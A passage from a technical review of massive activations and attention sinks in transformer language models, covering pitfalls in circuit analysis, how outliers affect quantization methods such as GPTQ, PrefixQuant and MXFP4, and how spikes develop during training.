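Composition scores can also miss a bias that the model does store. In GPT-2, the score between a query token x and a key token y, before scaling, is

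(W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K) = xᵀ M_QK y + b_Q · W_K y + terms that are the same for every y

The last terms don't affect the softmax because they add the same amount to every token's score. The composition score covers only the first term. The second contains the query bias b_Q, and Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that much of GPT-2's sink depends on this bias. One can read this part of the mechanism directly from the weights by computing the vector W_Kᵀ b_Q, which has one entry per dimension. In heads with a sink, it should have large entries in some of GPT-2's spike dimensions (138, 378 and 447).

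Normalization causes a different problem, because the effect of a write depends on the token, but a connection weight is the same for every token. At a Llama 2 7B spike token, RMSNorm divides by about 46, whereas at a token whose entries are all 0.2 in size it divides by 0.2. If a block adds 1 to a small entry, the next block's input changes by about 0.02 at the spike token and about 5 at the ordinary one, before the gain, which is a more than 200-fold difference. This follows from the formula for RMSNorm, though Merullo and colleagues did not measure its effect on their scores.

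An improved contribution formula, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues take from Ameisen and colleagues, can allow for such differences by placing a matrix J between the decoder and encoder vectors. J describes how a small change in the stream travels from one layer to the other, with attention shares and normalization divisors held at their values for a particular text. The correction is sensible, but it makes the result depend on that text as well as on the weights.

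Spike dimensions may also dominate norms and singular values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured this for feed-forward blocks, but it is still an inference for attention heads. If a later head has large weights in a spike dimension, any earlier component with even a small entry there will get a high composition score, whatever else it writes. This might have obscured the missing key connection in GPT-2, because the model's key matrices use the spike dimensions to create the sink. Removing the three dimensions and recalculating the scores for heads 4.11 and 5.5 would test this.

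Singular vectors can also mislead because they don't depend on the inputs a head receives. In Llama 2 7B, dimensions 2533 and 1415 spike together in a fixed proportion of about 2,557 to −1,507. The spikes therefore always lie along the direction (0.86, −0.51) in the plane of these two dimensions and contribute almost nothing along the perpendicular direction (0.51, 0.86). A head could have a very large singular value along the perpendicular direction and seem important, even though it never receives a large input along that direction.

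### A procedure for checking a circuit

A few inexpensive checks can catch most of these errors. None of them requires a large dataset, and the first needs only one token.

1. Run the first token through the model once, using the beginning-of-sequence marker if the model normally has one. Record the residual stream and each head's key and value for that token. These are the same for every text that starts with this token. In models such as Llama 2 7B, other spike tokens need a short text.
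2. Draw the sink as a separate node in the circuit. If a head gives the sink a share Aₜ of its attention and v* is the sink's value vector, the head adds Aₜ · W_O v* to token t, plus what it copies from other tokens. A connection should count as content passing between tokens only if it appears in the second part. Aₜ needs measuring on real text, since it shows when the head is idle.
3. Recompute each score with the spike dimensions set to zero in both matrices, after folding in the gains. This changes only the calculation and leaves the model intact. If a score collapses, the connection runs mainly through the spike dimensions and may belong to the sink.
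4. Compare the scores with those of random directions and of components from unrelated heads. GPT-2 small has 9,216 attention components. If their scores against one later head followed a normal distribution, about a dozen would be more than three standard deviations above the average by chance.
5. Replace the suspected component's activation with its mean while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour changes. The mean should come from the same position in many texts, as in the mean test of Sun, Chen and colleagues.

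The position matters in the last step because an average over all tokens can remove a spike or create new ones. Suppose a feed-forward unit has a value of 4,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere. Its average over a 4,096-token text is about 1, so using this average at every position would remove the spike. Over a 16-token prompt the average is 250, so using it would put a large value at 15 tokens where the unit was zero. In either case, the model might fail for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

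### Activations can mislead too

These precautions are still needed when running the model. Researchers often compare tokens with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If two vectors both have 64 in one dimension and unrelated entries of size 1 in 4,095 others, their cosine similarity is about 0.5, although they have nothing else in common.

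Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that this happens in real models, including BERT and GPT-2. Often just one to three dimensions dominated the similarity measures, and these generally weren't the ones that most affected the models' behaviour. Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, largely corrected the problem. When massive activations are present, it seems safer to exclude the spike tokens too, because a single value of 2,500 can strongly inflate a dimension's standard deviation.

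Learned feature dictionaries have a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild activations from a small number of features, usually by minimizing the squared error. If ordinary entries in Llama 2 7B are about 0.2 in size, the first token accounts for about 93% of the total squared length of all vectors in a text of 4,096 tokens. A dictionary that rebuilt only this token and returned zeros for the rest would appear to explain that same share. Researchers therefore often leave out the first token during training, but the dictionary then can't describe the sink, which has to be added to the circuit as a separate node.

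The WeightLens check requires similar care. A token fed to the model alone is also the first token. In Llama 2 7B it would almost always spike, so features in later layers would receive nearly the same vector whichever token was tested. Putting a beginning-of-sequence marker before the token should avoid this in models where the marker spikes instead.

### Correcting connection weights with data

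One response to these problems is to keep the connection weights but adjust them according to which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in 2025, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

corrected weight = raw weight × E[a_source · a_target] / E[a_target]

Here a_source and a_target are the activations of the two features, and E is the average over tokens in a dataset. If two features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero, however well their vectors match. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, the corrected weights often differ substantially from the raw ones, which makes the method sensitive to the choice of dataset.

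The formula has no safeguard against sink tokens. Suppose the source feature is active only at the first token, with a value of 2,500, and the target feature has a value of 1 at 42 of a text's 4,096 tokens, including the first. The corrected weight is then about 60 times the raw one, although the source contributes nothing at the other 41 tokens. Calculating the weights with and without the first token would reveal such cases.

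### Decomposing parameters with the help of activations

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into many simple components and learns when each one is needed. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone allow too many possible decompositions, so they use activations to choose among them. Their method writes the output of a matrix at token t as

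ŷₜ = Σ_c g_c(t) · (v_c · xₜ) · u_c

Component c reads along v_c and writes along u_c. The gate g_c(t) is 1 when a matching feature is active in the residual stream and 0 otherwise. The method is trained to reproduce both the matrix's output and the activations that control the gates.

To measure whether components have a recognizable meaning, the researchers showed a language model four texts that activate one component and one text from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They tested one matrix in each of three models:

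| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition tied to activations | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier decomposition method demonstrated on a four-layer model. In the two larger models, its components were recognized no better than chance. These figures come from a team with a competing method, but another group, working with GPT-2, also had trouble with VPD, as described below. The transcoder did slightly better than the new method on Qwen3 8B, so tying components to activations may matter more than the exact design.

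Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used them to trace the indirect-object circuit. They ranked connections by

E[ g₂ · g₁ · (v₁ · x) ] · (u₁ · v₂)

where the average measures how strongly the first component is active when the second one is, and the last factor measures how well their directions match. One component of duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names, and one of induction head 5.5 responds to repeated patterns. Both connect strongly to inhibition head 8.6. When the researchers deleted one query component and one key component from the weights of head 8.6, its attention to the second "John" largely disappeared.

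They also found a link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, the pair for which Merullo and colleagues had found no outlying component. But this link leads to one of head 5.5's value components, while the connection missing from the earlier study goes through the head's keys. The case study is also based mainly on one prompt, and many of the components they found remain only partly understood.

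The study doesn't test sink tokens, although one result suggests that it should. In head 4.11, the components in the four strongest query-key pairs are active at every token of the prompt except the first. Their inactivity there could be part of how the model treats the first token differently. The study also leaves LayerNorm out of its connection score between heads, for simplicity. A component that writes large values at the first token could therefore rank too high, because LayerNorm would shrink those values before they reached the next head.

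### Sparse factorization and sparse training

A circuit is easier to read if each of its parts has few connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate an existing weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. The default method minimizes the average error on a small sample of activations. Another version uses no data and minimizes the error in the weights themselves.

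In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 models, circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoders or a modified VPD to reach the same performance. The method also used less than 1% as much data. The original VPD never matched the accuracy of the other replacements in GPT-2, so the circuit comparison excludes it.

They also compared their method with an exact singular value decomposition of one GPT-2 matrix. The sparse version again needed fewer connections, but partly because of how they count them. Each singular component of that matrix connects to 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so it counts as 3,840 connections. If the sparse version has half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix and about 768 units, each unit has 1,536 on average. Comparing the number of units would be fairer.

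The default version of the method should preserve the spike well, because the input to W_down in a step-up block is enormous at spike tokens, so errors there dominate the average. The version without data gives every input direction equal weight and might lose part of the spike. When Yan and colleagues used the default version to replace all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, the model's loss was 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned the remaining weights. Measuring dimensions 138, 378 and 447 before and after fine-tuning would show whether damage to the spike contributed to the high loss.

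One experiment does show a sink, although it wasn't designed to find one. Removing a single query unit from head 3 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small shifted the head's attention sharply towards the first token, and some attention shares changed by as much as 0.775. A likely explanation is that the unit helped the query match particular content, and that without it the query bias had more influence. If so, the head attends to the first token by default when the query has no match, and a list of the head's strongest units wouldn't reveal this.

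Another approach is to train a model with mostly zero weights from the start, as Gao and colleagues did in 2025. The resulting circuits can be small enough for people to follow, but according to Yan and colleagues, such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. In their comparison, a sparsely trained GPT-2-sized model reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, while their factorized model, which started from a fully trained GPT-2, reached 3.44 after about 21 million additional tokens. Counting GPT-2's original training, the difference in total computation is much smaller than these figures suggest.

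The comparison covers prediction loss and four language tasks, but the reported scores don't separate the first token from the rest. Sparse weights wouldn't necessarily prevent a sink, because softmax still makes a head's attention shares add up to one, and a few nonzero weights are enough to connect a spike dimension to a key. Measuring the sink ratio and the largest activation in a sparsely trained model would show whether it has sinks and massive activations. If it does, they should be unusually easy to trace because the model has few connections.

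## Quantizing a model that has extreme activations

Llama 2 7B needs up to 13.8 GB of memory when it runs on 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores the numbers with fewer bits. In *SignRot*, Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a 4-bit version that needed 4.3 GB and ran 1.65 times as fast on the same graphics card. Extreme activations are one of the main obstacles to quantization, because a few bits can't accurately represent both 2,622 and 0.2.

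### One scale for a whole array

The simplest 8-bit method, absmax quantization, replaces each value x with a whole number q between −127 and 127:

q = round(127 · x / m)

Here m is the largest magnitude in the array. Multiplying q by the step size, m/127, gives an approximation of x.

In the residual stream that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in Llama 2 7B, the largest magnitude, m, is 2,622. With 8 bits, the step is 20.6, and every entry with a magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest magnitude is 10.6 and the median is 0.2, so only about 100 of some 40,000 entries stay nonzero. With 4 bits, q runs from −7 to 7 and the step grows to 375, so only the four massive activations stay nonzero.

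Real systems usually round the inputs of matrix multiplications instead, because low-bit arithmetic saves time there. Most of these inputs have just passed through RMSNorm, which shrinks the spike token's largest entries to about 55 and −32.5 before the gain is applied, while an ordinary token's entries are typically around 1. With gains of 1 and one 8-bit scale for all tokens, the step is 0.43, which is small enough for ordinary entries. With 4 bits, the step is 7.9, and nearly every ordinary entry rounds to zero. *SmoothRot* (2025) also notes that normalization before the query, key and value matrices removes much of the harm.

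### Why the two kinds need different remedies

A separate scale for each token largely solves this problem. If token t has scale sₜ and column k of the weights has scale rₖ, the product is approximately

yₜₖ ≈ sₜ · rₖ · Σⱼ qₜⱼ wⱼₖ

where q and w are the whole numbers. The hardware can add up products of whole numbers and apply both scales afterwards. A separate scale for each input dimension j would have to stay inside the sum, which would defeat the purpose.

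When the spike token has its own 4-bit scale, its entries of 55 and −32.5 become 55 and −31.4. Its entries of 0.004 round to zero, but they contributed almost nothing. The other tokens have their own, finer scales.

Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, so they spoil these separate scales too. If one entry is 20 and the rest are about 1, a 4-bit step is 2.9 and the rest become zero. Even 8 bits can be too few, as Dettmers and colleagues found when they measured perplexity on C4:

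| Method | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one scale per array | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, one scale per token and per weight column | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier dimensions in 16 bits | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Even with a separate scale for each token and each weight column, the quantized 13B model performs worse than the quantized 6.7B one. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits removes almost all of the degradation from quantization.

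### The input of the down-projection

A feed-forward block doesn't normalize its intermediate values before multiplying them by W_down, the down-projection, so extreme values enter the multiplication at full size. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, Gim and colleagues recorded an intermediate value of 1,510 at one token, while the largest value at an ordinary token was 0.54. If both tokens shared an 8-bit scale, its steps would be 11.9 wide, and every value at the ordinary token would round to zero.

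In Llama 2 7B, only layers 2 and 31 have tokens at which the square of one intermediate value exceeds the sum of the squares of all the others. These layers contain the step-up and step-down blocks, so quantization is difficult where the model creates and cancels its massive activations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, rounded activations to 4 bits with one scale per token and measured the squared error in the output of layer 2. Two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of this error. This share probably overstates the harm, because they measured the error before RMSNorm, which divides the spike token's vector by about 46. But an experiment by Gim and colleagues, described below, shows that the harm is real.

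### Keeping some dimensions in high precision

Dettmers and colleagues built LLM.int8(), the last method in the table, in 2022. It looks for input dimensions with at least one value above 6.0, multiplies those in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, and adds the results. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven dimensions needed 16-bit multiplication, which took about 0.1% more memory. Setting those dimensions to zero instead raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%.

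The drawback of LLM.int8() is that it could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues also point out that, without specialized hardware or software, splitting the multiplication cancels much of the expected gain.

### Moving scale from activations into weights

SmoothQuant, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, keeps everything in low precision. It divides each input dimension by a number and multiplies the matching weights by the same number:

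XW = (X S⁻¹)(S W)

S is a diagonal matrix with one number per dimension. If an outlier dimension is 20 times larger than the others, dividing it by 4 leaves it 5 times larger, while the matching weights become 4 times larger. Both the activations and the weights are then easy enough to round to 8 bits. After a normalization step, the division needs no extra computation because one can fold it into that step's gains.

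*SmoothRot* reports that scaling alone works poorly for massive activations, especially at low bit widths. Dividing an activation of 1,510 by 100 would still leave about 15, and the weights in that unit's column would become 100 times larger. The same unit has small values at other tokens, and the division would push them to zero.

### Rotating the activations

Rotating the activations spreads a large value over all dimensions, and rotating the weights to match leaves the product unchanged. QuaRot (2024) uses random Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. SpinQuant and DartQuant train some of the rotations. One can merge most rotations into the weights in advance, but the one before W_down follows a nonlinear step, so the model has to compute it every time it runs. Hadamard matrices have a fast algorithm for this, which a trained matrix would lack.

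Gim and colleagues compared these methods using 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2. All but one of the quantized rows use GPTQ, a weight-rounding method explained later in this section.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 5.47 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| QuaRot, weights rounded to the nearest value | 8.56 | 10.60 | 55.44 |
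| QuaRot | 6.10 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| SpinQuant | 6.08 | 7.85 | 6.38 |
| DartQuant | 5.97 | 7.49 | 4.93 |

The comparison between QuaRot and the other two methods isn't quite fair, because the QuaRot rows use a grid that is symmetric around zero, while SpinQuant and DartQuant fit the grid between each token's lowest and highest values. With that kind of grid, QuaRot reaches 6.06, 7.94 and 6.16, which removes most of SpinQuant's advantage but leaves DartQuant ahead. *ConQuR* (2026) reports that its trained rotations cause smaller rounding errors than DartQuant's in every layer of the three models it tested.

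Rotation is least effective at the down-projection. It spreads the value of 1,510 across all 11,008 entries, giving each a magnitude of 1,510/√11,008 ≈ 14.4, with half positive and half negative. The rotated entries that Gim and colleagues recorded all had magnitudes between 13.1 and 15.6. Most levels of a 4-bit grid from −15.6 to 15.6 are therefore wasted, because they lie between −13.1 and 13.1, where there are no entries.

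Studies disagree about whether rotation helps here. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the error in layer 2 from 54.63 to 7.88, but *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports that it increased the error in the same two layers that Gim and colleagues identified. The choice of grid may explain the disagreement. A symmetric grid stores the largest value exactly, so without rotation the token loses only its small entries, with a total squared error of about 3,400. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the rounding error after rotation at about 5,500. Without rotation, a grid fitted between the lowest and highest values can miss the largest value, 1,510, by up to about 50, and W_down then carries that error into the spike dimensions.

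Gim and colleagues' method, SignRot, removes the gap by flipping the signs of half the rotated entries, so that all of them lie between 13.1 and 15.6. It then fits the grid to that range, which makes the step about 12 times smaller. The researchers quantized one layer at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, SignRot reduced this distance by 61%, and by 64% on tokens without extreme values. Errors at one spike token therefore damage predictions throughout the text, presumably because later tokens attend to it.

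The gain for the whole model is small. On the same kind of grid, SignRot lowered QuaRot's perplexity from 6.06 to 6.05 in Llama 2 7B and from 7.94 to 7.88 in Llama 3 8B, averaged over ten runs. It helped more in Llama 3 70B (6.16 to 5.88), although that figure comes from a single run.

### Storing the sink tokens in a prefix

PrefixQuant keeps massive activations out of the text by placing tokens that develop them before it. In Llama 2 7B, only the first token and the first full stop or newline develop massive activations, so Chen and colleagues put a full stop, a newline and the beginning-of-sequence marker in front of every text.

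When the model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The prefix is always the same, so one can compute its keys and values once, in full precision, and load them into the cache. With this prefix, the largest input to W_down in layer 2 fell from over 1,500 to about 0.07, and the error fell to 0.04, compared with 7.88 for rotation.

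Chen and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to Llama 3 8B, with weights, activations and cache all quantized to 4 bits. The model's only prefix token is the beginning-of-sequence marker.

| Techniques, added in order | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | 1,282 |
| Rotation | 25.0 |
| Searching for the best scales | 11.7 |
| Prefix | 7.53 |
| Fine-tuning each block | 7.23 |

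The size of each improvement depends on the order in which the techniques are added, and the table doesn't show how well a prefix would work without rotation. But the prefix clearly helps in a way that rotation and better scales don't.

The prefix matters even more with static scales, which are chosen in advance instead of computed for each token. Static scales are faster, but all tokens must share them. With static activation scales, the prefix reduced perplexity from 141 to 7.93. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that a prefix also raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by more than 30 percentage points at 8 bits with static scales. Its method searches for the prefix tokens and then trains them. According to Chen and colleagues, such a search takes about 12 hours for this model, while theirs takes 12 seconds.

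Choosing a prefix requires knowing which tokens produce massive activations. The method suits Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B well. In models such as Mixtral 8x7B, where words like "and" can also produce them, it is less clear that adding a few tokens at the start would confine every massive activation to those tokens, so the text after the prefix needs checking too.

### The sink in a quantized cache

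The key-value cache can take up a lot of memory in long texts, so many systems quantize it too. A rounding error in the sink token's key changes the attention of nearly every later token, while an error in an ordinary token's key mainly affects the few tokens that attend to it.

Sink tokens are also difficult to round because some of their activations are unusually small, whereas the usual problem is large ones. Chen and colleagues found this in the keys and queries of spike tokens in Llama 2 7B. The largest entry in the median token's key was more than nine times that in the smallest token's key, and rotation didn't change this. If tokens share a quantization scale, much of the sink's key could round to zero.

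The simplest protection is to leave the sink tokens in 16 bits, as PrefixQuant does. In Llama 2 7B, each token's keys and values take up about 524 kB in 16 bits and 131 kB in 4 bits. Keeping three tokens in 16 bits adds about 1.2 MB to a 4-bit cache that takes up about 537 MB for 4,096 tokens.

### Quantizing only the weights

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in low precision and converts them back before each multiplication, so the activations keep their full range. It saves memory, and it speeds up generation because the hardware has less data to move. Ahmadian and colleagues note that this advantage levels off in large models, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

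Extreme activations still matter because they multiply the rounding errors in the weights. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, an error of 0.001 in a weight of W_down changes the output by 1.5 when the weight's input is 1,510, but by at most 0.0005 at the ordinary token. Two ways of rounding the weights can therefore have the same average weight error but very different effects on the output.

GPTQ uses this fact. As Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, explain, it looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize the error in the output:

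‖XŴ − XW‖²

X contains the layer's inputs on a sample of text called the calibration data. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for the error.

Suppose two inputs are always equal, both weights are 0.4, and the grid contains only whole numbers. The correct output is 0.8 times the input. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives 0 for both, so the output is 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The output error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 times the input, but the second weight is now further from its original value, so we couldn't identify this as the better choice without information about the inputs.

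According to *OCGQuant* (2026), AWQ uses activation statistics to find the most important weight channels and rescales them before rounding.

Spike tokens can dominate the calibration data. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the token with the value of 1,510 accounts for about 99.9% of the total squared size of the inputs to W_down in a 2,048-token text, if the other tokens resemble the ordinary one that Gim and colleagues measured. GPTQ would then choose the quantized weights almost entirely to reduce the error on that token. Storing the sink in a prefix avoids this. Chen and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to better scales once the extreme values were gone. The calibration text should start with the beginning-of-sequence marker if the model's inputs will have one in use, because the marker can change which tokens spike.

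The choice of text seems less important for finding the extreme values. Gim and colleagues computed their sign flips for Llama 3 8B from two datasets, with three samples each, and perplexity on WikiText-2 varied by at most 0.06. Calibrating on the dataset used for evaluation can still distort a comparison. Gim and colleagues both calibrated GPTQ and reported perplexity on WikiText-2, while Chen and colleagues calibrated on the Pile, another text collection, to avoid overfitting.

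### Protecting super weights

Super weights cause a problem when many weights share a scale. Suppose a block has one weight of 1 and the rest are about 0.02. A 4-bit grid that includes the large weight has steps of 0.14, so the rest round to zero. A grid fitted to the rest clips the large weight to a small fraction of its size. Yu and colleagues propose storing the super weight separately in full precision, which takes only a few bytes, and clipping the other large weights before rounding.

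Clipping a super weight is probably more harmful than rounding it. If the super weight in Llama 2 7B supplies the whole value in dimension 2533, a 10% rounding error in it turns the spike token's normalized vector by only about 3 degrees, while clipping it to a tenth of its size turns the vector by about 50 degrees. One forward pass with one prompt is usually enough to find a super weight, so protecting it takes little effort.

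### Four-bit floating-point formats

Recent hardware from AMD and NVIDIA supports 4-bit floating-point numbers. These numbers can have magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and small blocks of them share a scale. In MXFP4, a block has 32 values and its scale must be a power of two. In NVFP4, a block has 16 values, its scale is a more precise 8-bit number, and the whole array has a further scale.

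Small blocks limit the damage from an extreme value to at most 31 neighbours, but MXFP4 can also distort the extreme value itself. Its standard rule gives a block whose largest value is 55 a scale of 8. 55/8 is about 6.9, but the largest available number is 6, so the value becomes 6 × 8 = 48. This clipping can shrink a value by up to a quarter. NVFP4 allows a scale close to 55/6, which keeps the largest value within about 6% of the original.

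The same difference determines whether rotation helps. Egiazarian and colleagues show in theory and in tests that rotation improves MXFP4 but harms NVFP4 when the weights are simply rounded to the nearest value. NVFP4 already stores a block's largest value well, and rotation spreads that value's error over the block.

For MXFP4, rotating within each block works better than rotating the whole vector. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between power-of-two scales and the way full rotation spreads outliers across blocks. The down-projection also remains difficult to quantize during training. *ReQAT* (2026) found that leaving it unquantized substantially reduced the training loss with MXFP4, and that rotating within blocks while quantizing everything gave nearly the same loss.

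Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, tested many combinations of these techniques on six Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the average change in accuracy on five tasks, in percentage points.

| Change | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ instead of rounding to the nearest value | +1.32 | +0.78 |
| Rotation within blocks of 32 | +1.17 | −0.45 |
| 6-bit activations with 4-bit weights | +1.74 | – |

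Neither format was best for every model. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with the best MXFP4 setting and 82.7% with the best NVFP4 setting, compared with 85.4% without quantization. MXFP4 was ahead on a test of common-sense reasoning, 77.0% to 75.6%. With MXFP4 weights but 6-bit activations, the model solved 85.7% of the mathematics problems, which suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from the activations. The researchers work at AMD, which makes MXFP4 hardware. These results are also the best of many settings, so a setting chosen in advance may do slightly worse.

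### Choosing a method

People who train their own model can avoid much of the problem. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, report an 8-bit perplexity of 14.87 for a small model with a changed architecture and optimizer, compared with 63.4 for the usual recipe. For a finished model, the evidence suggests the following order:

1. If memory is the main constraint, quantize only the weights, using GPTQ or AWQ. Protect any super weights.
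2. If arithmetic speed matters too, run the model on a few texts and record the inputs of every matrix multiplication, including W_down. For each input, compare every token's largest value with the median token's, and every dimension's largest value with the median dimension's.
3. If a few tokens stand out, put them in a stored prefix. If that isn't possible, give each token its own scale and leave the sink's keys and values in 16 bits.
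4. If some dimensions stand out at most tokens, try SmoothQuant for 8 bits and rotation for 4-bit whole numbers. With MXFP4, rotate within blocks. With NVFP4, start without rotation.
5. If the loss is still too large, use more bits for the activations, or leave W_down unquantized in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 2 7B this affects just two of 32 layers.

### Signs that quantization has failed

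Perplexity on text outside the calibration data is the usual first check of a quantized model, but it can miss serious damage, so the model also needs testing on difficult tasks. When Chen and colleagues quantized Llama 3 8B to 4 bits with QuaRot, its perplexity rose from 6.14 to 8.41. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 62.1% to 34.3%, where guessing would score 25%. PrefixQuant reached 56.0%, still clearly below the original model.

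A quantized model needs a separate test on long texts, because an error that is invisible in short texts could change its behaviour in long ones. Suppose a sink's attention score exceeds every other token's score by 8.3, and rounding reduces this gap by 1. In a text of 64 tokens, the sink's share of attention falls from 98% to 96%. In a text of 4,096 tokens, it falls from 50% to 27%. Chen and colleagues measured their main perplexity results on texts of 2,048 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about texts fifty times as long.

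One can check the sink directly by comparing each head's attention to the sink token on the same text before and after quantization. Comparing the spike token's largest entries, including the ratio between them, also helps, since RMSNorm preserves that ratio and the sink's key depends on it. In a rotated model, one has to undo the rotation before comparing these entries, because the rotation spreads the spike over all the dimensions.

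If one of these checks fails, quantizing one layer at a time can locate the cause. Gim and colleagues found that quantizing layer 2 of Llama 3 8B changed the model's predictions more than quantizing any other layer. The model's massive activations also first appear in layer 2.

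## Training a model without massive activations or attention sinks

Quantization methods have to work around the extreme values in a finished model, but someone training a new model can try to prevent them. Massive activations and attention sinks respond to different changes in training, so a change that removes one can leave the other in place.

### How spikes develop during training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed massive activations from early training to the end. They trained three small models, focusing on one with 51 million parameters, and examined checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The usual magnitude threshold of 100 doesn't suit small models, so they tracked the largest activations at the sink token, whatever their size.

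Which dimensions spike depends on the random seed. The table shows the three largest dimensions in three training runs of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed.

| Run | Largest dimensions |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The default run's massive activations are in the three dimensions that Li clamped, and none of these dimensions recurs in the other runs. Llama 2 7B's use of dimensions 1415 and 2533 is therefore probably accidental too, and a second training run would likely put its massive activations elsewhere.

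In the default run, the three dimensions that ended up largest were the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. Many of the other large dimensions then shrank, and between steps 16,000 and 143,000 the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The few isolated spikes in a finished model are thus what remains of a larger group. McClendon and colleagues couldn't find out what determines which dimensions stay large.

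At step 16,000, removing one of the three dimensions lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, so the dimensions can partly compensate for one another. In the finished model, however, Li found that clamping the same three dimensions slightly raised attention to the sink. The stage of training or the method of removal may explain the difference.

The researchers suggest that suppressing individual dimensions would only move the sink to others, and they say the runs with different seeds confirm this. Those runs show that many dimensions can take on the role, but not that a new dimension takes over when someone blocks the old one partway through training. When the researchers set the weights that write the largest dimension to zero in the 51M model, the same dimension grew back.

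### Weight decay and other training settings

Weight decay limits how large the spikes become. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, updates a weight vector w as follows:

w ← w − η (g + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient after a rescaling described below, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

McClendon and colleagues describe the growth of a spike as a contest between the gradient and the decay. Suppose the gradient's push weakens as 1/m, where m is the size of the spike, and the pull of weight decay grows in proportion to m. Growth then stops when

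c/m = λm, which gives m = √(c/λ)

where c is a constant. Quadrupling the weight decay should halve the peak. In a series of runs with different values of λ, the peak did scale roughly as 1/√λ, but the researchers used this result to choose the 1/m rule, so it isn't an independent test. The growth before the peak gives better support. A push of c/m with little decay makes m grow with the square root of time, and the length of the weights that write the spike grew in just this way.

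The most direct experiment continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median magnitude kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. Weight decay therefore controls the general scale of the activations. The evidence that it also controls the spike is weaker, because the spike levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

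The later decline is also harder to explain than the peak. While the spike shrank, the weights that produce it grew from 10.8 to 11.5 in length, but the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Something upstream must have changed, but the researchers don't know what.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested weight decay and other settings at a much larger scale, in their 7B models:

| Setting | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
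|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Four times the learning rate | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| No decline in the learning rate | 2,870 | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| Adam's β₂ at 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

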